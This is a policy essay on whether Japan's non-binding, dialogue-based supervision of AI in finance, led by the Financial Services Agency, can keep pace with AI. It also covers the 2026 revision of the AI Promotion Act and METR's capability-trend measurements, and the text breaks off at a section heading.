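# Can Non-Binding, Dialogue-Based Supervision Keep Pace with AI? Japan's Approach in Finance and Beyond

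## The Japanese approach and the argument for it

Japan oversees the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in its banks, insurers and securities firms mainly through dialogue and non-binding guidance. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), the national financial supervisor, surveys firms, holds forums, and issues discussion papers and requests that firms have no legal duty to follow. It revises its advice as the technology changes. The question is whether such oversight can keep pace with AI, or whether a country needs enforceable rules.

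*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions. It describes Japan and Singapore as relying heavily on coordination and guidance to industry, while the European Union has built a legal model around classes of risk.

Japanese financial firms took up AI quickly. The FSA's *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025) cites a Bank of Japan survey from April and May 2024, which found that around 30% of financial institutions already used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Including those still running trials, the share was around 60%. In the FSA's own survey that autumn, more than 90% of the 130 firms that replied used AI of some kind, though replying was voluntary and keen users may have been more likely to reply. The FSA thinks AI could become as basic to finance as the internet is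 now. It also warns that AI could lead to opaque or unfair decisions about customers, provide new tools for fraud, and affect the stability of the financial system.

### Rules, advice and the bodies that issue them

Binding rules are statutes, regulations and orders that an authority can enforce with penalties or the loss of a licence. Under Japan's Banking Act, for example, a company needs a licence to run a bank, and the authorities can suspend the bank's business or withdraw its licence if it breaks the law.

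Soft law means guidelines, discussion papers, requests and codes that state expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. The FSA's Discussion Paper, which is soft law, describes difficulties that firms have with AI and how some of them cope. It tells readers not to treat the list as conditions they must meet before using AI.

Supervision means continually checking how licensed firms behave, for example by inspecting a bank's loan files, and getting them to correct what is wrong. In dialogue-based supervision, the authority learns from firms and steers them through repeated exchanges instead of fixed rules, as the FSA did when it followed its 2024 survey with interviews.

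Administrative guidance is a request or advice from a Japanese authority that the recipient has no legal duty to follow. On 22 May 2026, for instance, the FSA and the Bank of Japan asked financial firms to take short-term measures against threats from the most capable AI models. The FSA also issues supervisory guidelines, which set out what its supervisors check. These are not statutes either, but the FSA can back them with its powers over licensed firms, so advice is harder to distinguish from a command in finance than in most industries.

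The FSA licenses and supervises banks, insurers and securities firms. The Bank of Japan, the central bank, also examines the institutions that hold accounts with it. The Japan AI Safety Institute evaluates AI systems, researches their safety and helps develop standards, but does not license or punish anyone. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set it up in February 2024, according to tcl-portal's *Japan's AI Governance* (2026), a guide for foreign companies.

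### The national framework

The FSA works within a national policy that also relies on soft law. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues the policy's most detailed document, the AI Guidelines for Business, together with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The two ministries merged three older sets of guidelines into version 1.0 in April 2024. The law firm AMT (2025) dates version 1.01 to November 2024 and version 1.1 to March 2025. The current edition, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), is dated 31 March 2026.

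The ministries call the Guidelines "non-binding soft law" and address them to three kinds of business. Developers build AI models and systems, providers put those systems into products and services, and business users use them in their own work. One company can hold several roles. A bank that gives its staff a writing assistant bought from another company is a business user, and it may also become a provider if it offers customers a chatbot. Ten principles apply to all three groups, including safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The main text covers why a business should act and what it should aim for, and an appendix covers how to achieve it.

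A government study group on AI institutions next considered whether Japan also needed a law, and published an interim report in February 2025. It recommended combining statutes with soft law, respecting firms' own initiative, and limiting legal regulation to matters that firms could not handle voluntarily. According to the FSA, the report also found that the share of Japanese people who believe AI is safe to use under current law is significantly lower than in other countries. The FSA treats that distrust as an obstacle to adoption, which helps explain why Japanese officials present risk control and the promotion of AI as one task.

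Parliament passed the resulting law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. It came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the government's page on the Act. The English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Most of its 28 articles give tasks to the state. Four matter most here:

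- **Article 7** covers businesses that develop, provide or use AI. They "must cooperate" with government measures under the Act, whereas research institutes and citizens need only "endeavor" to.
- **Article 13** has the government draw up guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. It did so in December 2025.
- **Article 16** has the government collect information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed citizens' rights, and give businesses guidance and advice on the strength of what it learns.
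- **Article 18** has the government adopt an AI Basic Plan, which sets the direction of policy across ministries.

The government can therefore ask a company for information about its AI and advise it to change course. If the company declines, the Act does not provide for a fine, a binding order or the loss of a licence. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* interprets Article 16 as a basis for administrative guidance and adds that the government may publish relevant information. Publicity could hurt a firm that values its reputation. However, Article 16 does not explicitly mention publication; it refers to providing information and taking "other necessary measures".

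### The revisions of 2026

Both the plan and the Act came up for revision within about a year. The government adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (June 2026) reported that it released a draft revision about six months later because the technology had advanced so fast. The drafters had in mind models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the cyberattacks they could assist. On 10 July the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers under the Prime Minister, settled the draft of the second plan. The Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸) records in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026) that Prime Minister Takaichi also announced a review of the AI Promotion Act at that meeting, along with a stronger AI Safety Institute, so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI.

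The review moved quickly. A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October and had an outline by 18 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that a government panel outlined a bill with penalties and stronger state powers on 27 November. The government had yet to finalise the bill and submit it to parliament at that point.

The fullest account of the November outline is 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), from a Japanese news site. Providers of AI capable enough to play a central part in a serious cyberattack, or in chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand reports, recommend measures and issue orders. A provider that neglected its safety measures would be punished only if it then failed to comply when the state intervened. The law would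 also cover foreign services if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Among its reasons, the working group noted that some businesses, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16.

The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year, but the outline of 18 November contained no figures.

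The bill would directly change little for most financial firms. The working group wants existing laws and guidelines to keep handling AI risks in general, and it urges caution about placing the same duties on companies that build another firm's model into their own services, as banks usually do. If the bill passes in this form, Japan will have binding rules for the makers of the most capable models but will still rely on dialogue with the banks that use them.

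### Agile governance and technology neutrality

The soft-law part of the system rests on two ideas. One is agile governance, a Japanese policy approach that continually repeats risk analysis, rule setting, operation and evaluation instead of fixing rules in advance. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer questions about loans. Its staff first work out what could go wrong, such as a misquoted interest rate, and set an internal rule, perhaps that a person checks every answer about prices. They run the service and log its mistakes. Then they compare the log with their goals, rewrite the rule and start again.

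Officials apply the same cycle to their own documents. The ministries describe the Guidelines as a "living document" and have issued four editions in just under two years. The AI Promotion Act has a slower version of this cycle, a clause that requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social change. That clause is the basis for the 2026 review.

Agile governance depends on stating goals instead of detailed steps, because a rule that prescribes one method of testing a model goes out of date when the method does. A goal such as "customers get accurate information" still applies when testing methods change, but each firm has to work out what the goal requires.

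The other idea is technology neutrality, which means that existing law applies whether or not a firm uses AI. For example, Japanese law requires a bank to verify a new customer's identity, and the bank is still responsible if software does the checking. So although Japan has no AI statute for finance, binding law on lending, data protection and money laundering already covers much of what a bank does with AI. The soft law supplements it.

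Much of that soft law explains how existing rules apply to AI. The FSA promises to provide "safe harbors" by clarifying how regulations apply, so that firms know in advance that certain conduct is acceptable. Its starting point is neutrality, but it may review laws and guidelines where the characteristics of AI call for it, and it has not ruled out rules specific to AI.

### The argument in seven premises

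No official document sets out the whole case for this approach in order. Pieced together, it needs seven premises:

1. AI changes faster than legislation.
2. Supervisors who are in dialogue with firms notice changes, and adjust to them, faster than lawmakers do.
3. Firms follow advice that does not bind them.
4. The advice is clear enough to act on.
5. The supervisor's judgement stays independent of the firms it talks to.
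6. The dialogue reaches those whose choices create the risk.
7. Binding rules would do worse.

Each premise supports a different part of the argument. Slow legislation is a problem for any government, and by itself it does not favour dialogue over, say, a regulator that can issue binding orders overnight. Quick notice does little good if firms ignore the advice or cannot tell how to follow it. Firms might also follow clear advice promptly and still be no safer, if industry has shaped the advice to suit itself or if the danger starts with a company outside the dialogue. Even a system that meets all these conditions must be compared with binding rules before anyone can call it the better choice.

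The two ministries that issue the AI Guidelines for Business state the first premise outright in the preface, where they say that lawmaking and enforcement lag behind the development of AI. Officials state the second premise only in part. The FSA considers it important, given the speed of innovation, to assess policy flexibly through dialogue with financial institutions. That is a reason to expect dialogue to be quick, but the FSA does not say how quick, or compared with what.

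The ministries give firms a reason to comply, warning that a business may lose opportunities and value if society judges its efforts inadequate, but they offer no evidence that firms do comply. The tcl-portal guide goes further and calls such guidelines "technically voluntary but functionally the baseline", though this is an outside observer's description, not an official claim.

Officials do not state the next three premises in the preface to the Guidelines or the introduction to the Discussion Paper, where they make their case. On clarity, they promise only to explain how regulations apply. They do not mention independence. The ministries present the involvement of companies, academics and civil society in drafting as a strength, and the FSA promises not to discourage firms unduly, but neither explains how officials guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator persistently favours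 the industry it oversees at the public's expense. On reach, the FSA writes of dialogue with financial institutions. However, many of the risks it lists depend partly on decisions at the companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and the FSA does not license those companies.

Officials do state the seventh premise, but in a weaker form than the argument needs. The ministries write that rules with detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations". This does not establish whether such rules would control risk better or worse. The objection is also limited to detailed rules, like those in parts of the European Union's AI Act. It barely applies to a short statutory duty to report serious incidents, which would be binding without being detailed.

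## How the Financial Services Agency runs its dialogue on AI

The FSA has completed one full cycle of its dialogue on AI. It surveyed firms in late 2024, published the first Discussion Paper in March 2025, held the Forum between June and December of that year, and issued a revised paper in March 2026. The cycle took 17 months from the first questionnaire to the revision.

### The 2024 survey

The survey ran from 3 October to 15 November 2024. The FSA asked firms what they used AI for, whether they built or bought it, what obstacles they faced, what internal rules they had, and what they wanted from the FSA. Banks and other deposit-takers made up about 40% of the 130 respondents, and securities firms and insurers each made up a little over 10%. The FSA also interviewed some of the firms and their technology suppliers.

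The figure of over 90% using AI includes older tools, such as software that reads text from scanned forms, so the answers on generative AI are more informative. Among firms using AI, over 70% let ordinary staff use generative AI widely, mostly to summarise, translate and correct documents. About half used an unmodified general-purpose model, without connecting it to their own data. Very few showed customers a model's answers directly. Firms worried about hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false information, so they usually kept an employee between the model and the customer.

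The FSA acknowledges the survey's limits. Replying was voluntary, the number of replies varied by sector, and the questions were not tailored to any sector. The FSA therefore did not analyze the results in detail by type or size of firm, and the survey cannot show whether, for example, small regional banks were falling behind large ones. The FSA relied instead on written comments and interviews, which it published without naming the firms. One firm had connected a model to its internal documents and found that the answers did not improve, because the documents still included outdated company rules.

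Firms also told the FSA which rules they found unclear. Rules on personal data came first, followed by those on IT governance, model risk management, and cybersecurity.

### The first Discussion Paper

In version 1.0, the FSA sorts the firms' difficulties with AI into three groups. Some, such as poor data, also affect older kinds of AI. Others, such as explaining why a system gave a particular answer, have become worse with generative AI. Generative AI has also created a few new ones, including hallucination.

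The FSA wrote the paper without an expert panel or any other open process, as it acknowledged in an August 2025 article in the weekly 金融財政事情. It published the paper to present its analysis and plans and invite opinions on them. Many respondents asked for more examples of what other firms were doing.

In the paper, the FSA also warns firms of the "risk of not taking actions", which is unusual for a supervisor. It says a firm left behind by new technology may eventually struggle to provide good financial services. It repeats the warning in version 1.1. In both versions, it also tells firms not to be unduly intimidated by the risks of AI, and promises to use dialogue and similar means to deal with problems that arise from innovation.

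### The Forum

Version 1.0 announced a study group with outsiders, which became the AI Public-Private Forum. The FSA's slides for the first meeting set out a plan for seven meetings, about one a month, streamed on YouTube. The first was for collecting concerns, the next five were for particular subjects, one each, and the last was for preparing the revision of the paper. In the end the FSA held four. The second meeting was more than a month late, but the revised paper came out on schedule in March 2026.

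The programme for the first meeting, on 18 June 2025, listed fourteen bodies, including the Bank of Japan and the associations of banks, insurers, securities firms and accountants. The panel that followed had executives from Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, the insurer Tokio Marine, Microsoft Japan, Amazon's cloud business in Japan, and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. The Japanese Bankers Association reported that banks were using generative AI for a growing range of tasks but still limited its direct use with customers because of the risks.

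The concerns that speakers raised in June shaped the later agendas:

- **18 September:** The subject was data. Speakers in June had asked whether a firm should copy its records into one central store or let AI work on each database where it is. The FSA invited an association that promotes the use of financial data and the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu to present.
- **5 November:** This meeting covered personal data and services for customers. Some participants had said that they did not know what risk management to carry out and needed guidance. The FSA's programme had a lawyer and a privacy-technology association, followed by the securities group Daiwa, the banking group Mizuho and the insurer Aflac.
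- **23 December:** The subject was how firms govern their own use of AI. The speakers on the FSA's programme were the head of the Japan AI Safety Institute, who is also an executive at the insurer SOMPO, the AI Governance Association, and Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

The same executives from Sumitomo Mitsui and Tokio Marine were on the panel at all four meetings. Anyone could watch, and the FSA put the slides on its website, but the programmes list no consumer organisation among the speakers. None of the meetings was devoted to cybersecurity, although it was fourth on the firms' list of unclear subjects. The FSA took it up more directly in the closed cyber working group in May 2026.

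### What changed in version 1.1

The Japanese text of the revised paper, *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), gives the reasons the FSA (金融庁) revised it. The Forum had shown that firms were taking up AI very quickly. AI services for customers had barely existed at the time of the survey, but some firms now offered them within narrow limits and others were preparing to. In August 2025, one firm had introduced a generative AI avatar to answer enquiries and handle changes of address. Firms had also begun to settle on common ways of managing the risks.

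| Subject | Version 1.0 (March 2025) | Version 1.1 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in services for customers | Very rare; an employee usually checks the output | Early examples, and four groups of safeguards |
| AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | No section | A short section on possible uses |
| Personal data | Questions that firms find unclear | Experts' answers to four of them |
| Rules for securities firms | No section | One question answered, two left open |
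| What the FSA hopes firms will do | Redesign their processes, develop uses, involve top management | The same, plus share knowledge across the industry |
| Regional banks | General encouragement to cooperate | A planned trial with public funding |

The FSA did not repeat its survey for the revision, so the figures in version 1.1 still come from autumn 2024 and were more than 15 months old on publication. The FSA mentions a newer Bank of Japan survey, from September 2025, but does not give its results. The new material in version 1.1 therefore comes mainly from firms and experts who spoke at the Forum, many of them from large companies.

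Personal data is one example of a question that moved through the cycle. Firms said in the survey that they did not understand how the law applied to AI, the FSA put the subject on the November agenda, and version 1.1 contains the experts' views. For example, a bank that types customer details into a generative AI service should normally treat the provider as a contractor handling personal data. The bank has to supervise the provider and confirm that it will not train its model on the details without the bank's instruction. If the service is foreign, the restriction on sending data abroad depends on where the provider is located, not where its servers are, although the servers' location still matters for security. The FSA presents these as experts' views, not its own rulings.

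### The four groups of safeguards

The largest addition is a set of measures that firms were using or considering for customer-facing AI services, such as a securities firm's chatbot that answers questions about investment funds. The FSA's *Overview of Revisions to AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* sorts these measures into four groups: design and testing, guidance and warnings for customers, review and monitoring, and governance.

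Before launch, the firm can restrict the chatbot to approved material through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in chosen documents and the model answers from them. It can add filters to block improper statements, such as a guarantee that a fund will make money. It might begin with routine paperwork, move on to investments only after gaining experience, and let customers choose a human adviser from the start. It tests all of these measures before release.

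When a customer opens the chat, the firm discloses that the answers come from AI and may be wrong. The chatbot shows its sources. At set points, it continues only after the customer confirms that they have understood. The customer can switch to a member of staff at any time.

Afterwards, the firm keeps logs of the conversations, looks for bad answers and, if necessary, contacts the customers who received them. It can also measure whether the chatbot steers people towards particular products, write down how the chatbot chooses its recommendations, and have a third party review that logic.

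The governance measures apply throughout. Top management takes part, front-line staff learn how the technology works, and riskier uses get stricter checks. The firm sets clear goals and keeps adjusting its controls, in line with agile governance.

The FSA offers no data on how well any of these measures work, and some were still plans when firms described them at the Forum. The FSA nonetheless intends to refer to the list when firms ask for advice about AI. But it states that the paper does not set out what its supervisors will check.

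The FSA's question-and-answer article *Japan's Approach to AI* gives three reasons why hallucination is hard to control. False answers sound convincing. Firms may have little incentive to pay for human checks, because expert review can cancel out the savings from AI. And some developers disclaim liability in their terms of service, which leaves the customer with the loss. The article proposes better technology, human oversight before answers reach customers, and compensation through liability insurance or a special fund. The list in Version 1.1 covers technical safeguards and human review but has no compensation scheme.

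### A legal question answered

Securities firms also brought the FSA a legal problem. A firm may want generative AI to learn from records of conversations with customers, so that the AI can help salespeople or eventually recommend products itself. In many groups, a subsidiary builds the computer systems and needs the records to do so. But those conversations can contain non-public information, such as an unannounced merger mentioned by a customer who runs a listed company.

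Japanese rules restrict what the firm can do with such a record. In *AIディスカッションペーパー（第1.1版）の公表*, FSA official 那須 summarises the relevant rule as generally banning securities firms from passing non-public information about issuers and certain others to their parent companies or subsidiaries. The rule exempts information needed for the "maintenance and management" of computer systems, as long as the firm has proper measures to stop leaks from the department doing that work.

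Firms were unsure whether they had to remove the non-public information before handing over the records. If building a new AI system did not count as maintenance and management, the exception would not apply. They would then have to either search every conversation for sensitive passages, which is slow and easy to get wrong, or do without the data.

The FSA answered that the phrase has long been understood to include developing systems. A firm therefore does not necessarily have to remove the non-public information first. It can give its systems subsidiary the conversation data needed to build the AI, provided the measures against leaks are in place. If the records contain personal data, the firm must also supervise the subsidiary as a contractor.

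This is what the FSA means by providing safe harbours through clarification. It set out an interpretation that, by its own account, was not new, without changing the law or creating an exemption. A firm with good lawyers may already have known the answer, but other firms gained a published statement from their supervisor that they could show to a cautious compliance department.

Two related questions remain open. One is whether a firm may give data scientists access to the same conversations without breaching its duty to keep inside information from staff who do not need it. The FSA says that such access does not automatically mean the firm's controls are inadequate, but that the answer depends on the case. The other is when a recommendation from an AI system counts as "solicitation", which makes sales conduct rules apply. That also depends on the case, and the FSA wants firms to specify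 first how they would use the AI and approach customers.

In *AI時代の金融商品取引規制*, a commentary from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, 安野 (2026) argues that the second question is part of a wider problem. The current rules assume that a person explains and sells the product. Once an AI agent can recommend an investment and carry out the trade, lawyers also have to work out how to judge whether the product suits the customer, where advice ends and managing the customer's money begins, and who is responsible.

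### Other ways to reach the FSA

Firms can also put questions to the FSA without waiting for its next paper. Its Fintech Support Desk, which opened in 2015, takes legal and other enquiries from businesses working on new financial services. By December 2025 it had handled 2,603 consultations, 223 of them since December 2024. These cover fintech in general. Some concerned AI, for example in chatbots and investment advice, but the FSA does not say how many.

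The desk does not answer in writing, so that it can reply quickly. A firm therefore has no document to rely on if the FSA later takes a different view. Firms that need a written answer can apply to a separate government programme, set up under the Industrial Competitiveness Enhancement Act, that clarifies legal grey zones.

The Fintech Proof-of-Concept Hub is for firms that want to try something without precedent. The FSA forms a team to support the experiment, brings in other ministries where necessary, and publishes the results, including the legal findings. The AI project it describes in both versions of the paper is an old one, with results published in August 2018. Firms tested whether AI could check sales conversations for breaches of the rules and pick out customers' complaints.

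The FSA also meets industry associations regularly. *The Main Issues Raised by the Japan Financial Services Agency* (Mondo Visione, 2025) lists a meeting with the major banks in every month from February to July 2025. AI is only a small part of these meetings. When the FSA met the Japan Securities Dealers Association on 14 April 2026, version 1.1 was the first of twelve items, which also included money laundering and insider trading. The FSA encouraged firms with concerns about risk management or the law to consult it "without hesitation" (FSA, 2026). The record of the meeting includes the points that the FSA raised but not the association's replies.

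These conversations are part of ordinary supervision. In July 2025 the FSA told regional banks that it was integrating its supervision and inspection more closely and moving the monitoring of cybersecurity and business conduct under the head of its Supervision Bureau.

### From existing rules to new law

The FSA has a set order for deciding when dialogue is no longer enough. It starts by urging firms to follow the laws, supervisory guidelines and principles that already apply to them, whether or not they use AI. It then uses its dialogue with firms to examine whether those requirements are clear enough and deal adequately with the risks. If it finds a serious gap, it will first consider revising principles or guidelines. It does not rule out legislation but, in line with the government's February 2025 policy, would keep it for problems that firms cannot be expected to solve on their own.

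If the chatbot that recommends funds misled customers, the FSA would first apply the existing rules on sales. If those left a serious gap, it would look at its guidelines, and it would turn to legislation only if it did not expect firms to fix the problem themselves.

This order keeps rules from being added before anyone understands the problem, and guidelines are usually quicker to change than statutes. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on the FSA's judgement. Version 1.1 does not define a serious gap, set a deadline for the FSA's examination, or provide a test for deciding that voluntary effort has failed. The FSA also relies partly on the firms to point out gaps.

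The changes so far have not included legislation. In March 2025 the Center for Financial Industry Information Systems added items on AI to its security standards for financial firms' computers. To address the open questions about securities firms, the FSA expects to work through specific cases with firms and their associations, then publish interpretations or help the industry develop common practices. It may also have to adjust its approach to personal data if a proposed amendment to the privacy law passes. The amendment would let firms collect certain sensitive data without consent if they use it only for statistics and similar general analysis.

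The FSA's most practical plan is a trial of generative AI for regional banks, which often lack specialists of their own. In the trial, funded by the supplementary budget for the 2025 fiscal year, AI will use a bank's documents to answer customers' enquiries, or look up a business's accounts for staff. The FSA will check these uses against the law and compliance requirements, improve them, and use the lessons to write a usage policy for other regional banks. The agency also invites comments by email on its *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), as it did with version 1.0.

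## What keeping pace means and how to measure it

The FSA took 12 months to revise its Discussion Paper. Whether that was fast depends on what the FSA was trying to keep up with, and on whether the measurement ends when the FSA publishes a document or when firms change what they do.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is that governments struggle to change the law as fast as technology changes. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as technology affecting society too quickly for laws and regulations to protect people. His example is nanotechnology. Some 15 years earlier, people in discussions he joined had insisted that only statutes could govern it, but the United States still had no statute specific to it. Marchant thinks governments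 should use soft law instead of waiting, though he calls it "far from a perfect tool".

The mismatch is large for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Its example is rules that apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more computing power while it answers, so a training threshold may no longer pick out the models lawmakers had in mind.

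Not everyone accepts that law always lags behind technology. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* dates this idea to at least the early twentieth century and reports that the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls it the "law-lag narrative". One expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) called it an old argument and "not universally true", because regulation sets out society's expectations and technology has to meet them.

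Acting faster would not solve the whole problem. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and by the time they are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily. For instance, before a bank hands its customer service to a chatbot, a supervisor could easily ask for changes but would not know which mistakes to expect. Five years later, the mistakes are on record, but changes are harder to make because the bank has closed its call centre and signed a long contract with the supplier. Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and concludes that the real question is when to regulate.

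Dialogue offers a partial solution. *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, recommends early and continuous collaboration because at first the people developing a technology may be the only ones who know what it could do. If they tell the supervisor, it learns of problems while they are still easy to fix. This works only if the supervisor talks to the people who have the knowledge, but a bank that buys a model from another company may know little more about it than the supervisor does.

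### Capability, adoption and harm

A supervisor can try to keep pace with what AI can do, how firms use it, or the damage it causes, and these change at different speeds. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, points out that companies may adopt robots more slowly than the underlying models improve, because they have to buy equipment, certify its safety and reorganise work. Financial firms have delays too. ChatGPT had been publicly available for almost two years when the FSA ran its survey in late 2024, yet very few financial firms let customers see a model's answers directly.

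The FSA has kept up fairly well with the adoption of AI. Its list of safeguards for customer-facing AI came out six or seven months after the avatar service of August 2025, while such services were still uncommon. It is less confident about keeping up with advances in capability, and warns in its notice on the revised paper that advances in technology may significantly alter the challenges it has identified.

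AI can harm banks before they adopt it, since criminals can use it to steal from them. A supervisor that studied only its firms' own AI projects would miss that danger. The public cares most about harm, but counts of defrauded customers or successful attacks come too late to help the people counted.

### The response lag in four parts

The response lag is the time between a change in AI capability and a change in what supervised firms actually do. It has four parts:

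L = N + D + P + A

- **N, noticing:** the time until the supervisor learns of the change and sees that it matters.
- **D, deciding:** the time it takes to settle on a response.
- **P, publishing:** the time it takes to draft, approve and issue the response.
- **A, adoption by firms:** the time until firms have changed their systems, contracts or routines.

Economists divide delays in government policy similarly. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman on three lags, the first being the time between the need for action and the recognition of that need. Econlib's *What do you mean by policy lags* adds that the last textbook lag, between a policy and its impact, may be two separate lags. A central bank can take steps to loosen policy some time before policy is actually looser, and demand responds later still. Likewise, a supervisor can publish good advice long before any bank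 is safer.

Dialogue helps most with noticing, because firms can report a problem before it appears in any statistics. Its effect on deciding is mixed, because the supervisor can try out an idea on the people who would have to carry it out, but meetings take time to arrange. Publishing is quick mainly because soft law does not have to pass through parliament, which is true with or without dialogue. Dialogue may shorten adoption if firms hear what is coming and start early, though a bank must still find the money, test the new controls and train its staff. An early start makes the stages overlap, so the total lag is less than the sum of the four.

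The FSA's work on personal data gives a rough idea of where the process takes time. Firms said in the survey that the rules on personal data were unclear. The Forum discussed those rules almost a year later, and the FSA published the experts' answers four months after that. The FSA may have felt less urgency because this was a legal question rather than a sudden advance in AI. Even so, it heard about the problem early, and most of the time passed after that.

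The last part, adoption, is unknown. Without a new survey, the FSA's papers do not show how many firms have since changed their contracts with AI suppliers or introduced the safeguards on its list. A supervisor could revise a document often without changing what banks do. Some firms were already using the safeguards when the FSA wrote them down, while others may take years to catch up. A useful measure of adoption would therefore be the time until a given share of firms, say nine in ten, had made the change.

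This gap in the evidence is common. Marchant reports in his Carnegie Council article that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI from around the world and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

Liu proposes a stricter test, under which a response counts only if it changes an enforceable obligation, starts a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Neither version of the Discussion Paper would pass, although the publicly funded trial for regional banks might. This test is too strict for dialogue because it nearly rules out success in advance. If banks read a discussion paper and changed their controls, the lag ended, whether or not anyone had compelled them. But Liu is right that publishing a paper should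 not itself count as ending the lag.

### How far AI advanced between the two papers

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities grow. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, several times each. The tasks in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, range from picking out a file by its name, which takes seconds, to an eight-hour job of speeding up software that tests trades against past data. METR's standard method, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,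 set out formally, fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 3.3 times (12 / 3.6) in the 12 months between the two versions of the Discussion Paper, growing roughly tenfold (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

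The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. When the FSA published version 1.0, METR's estimate was about seven months, which Kwa and colleagues had calculated from models released since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the blogger ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
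|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Kwa and colleagues, for 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |

In March 2025, a supervisor planning annual revisions could have expected horizons to roughly triple between editions. At the newer rate, the supervisor would have to revise about every six months to keep the change between editions the same.

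METR's measurements from around the two publication dates provide a check. In March 2025 the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, some 14 times as long. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements. But even 5.3 hours would be a sixfold increase, so the slow estimate looks too low for that year.

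### Why the time horizon is a rough guide to financial risk

A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the risk to a bank, or even ten times the ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put annual growth between about 8 and 13 times.

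The tasks are also unlike most of a bank's work. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that they are "cleaner" than real work and that horizons vary greatly between fields. Progress on work that needs judgement is harder to establish. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

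Reliability matters in finance, where no bank would let a chatbot quote interest rates if it were right only half the time. In METR's 2025 data, the tasks AI models could complete with 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those they could complete with 50% success. METR does not report a figure for 99% success because measuring it would take many more tasks.

Financial risk also depends on factors that model tests don't measure, such as how many customers use a service, how much money it can move and whether an employee checks the output. The horizon is probably most informative about cyberattacks, since METR tests cybersecurity skills directly and attackers don't need a bank's permission to use a new model. It is much less informative about whether a chatbot's investment advice suits a retired customer.

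### Whether rules about outcomes avoid the problem

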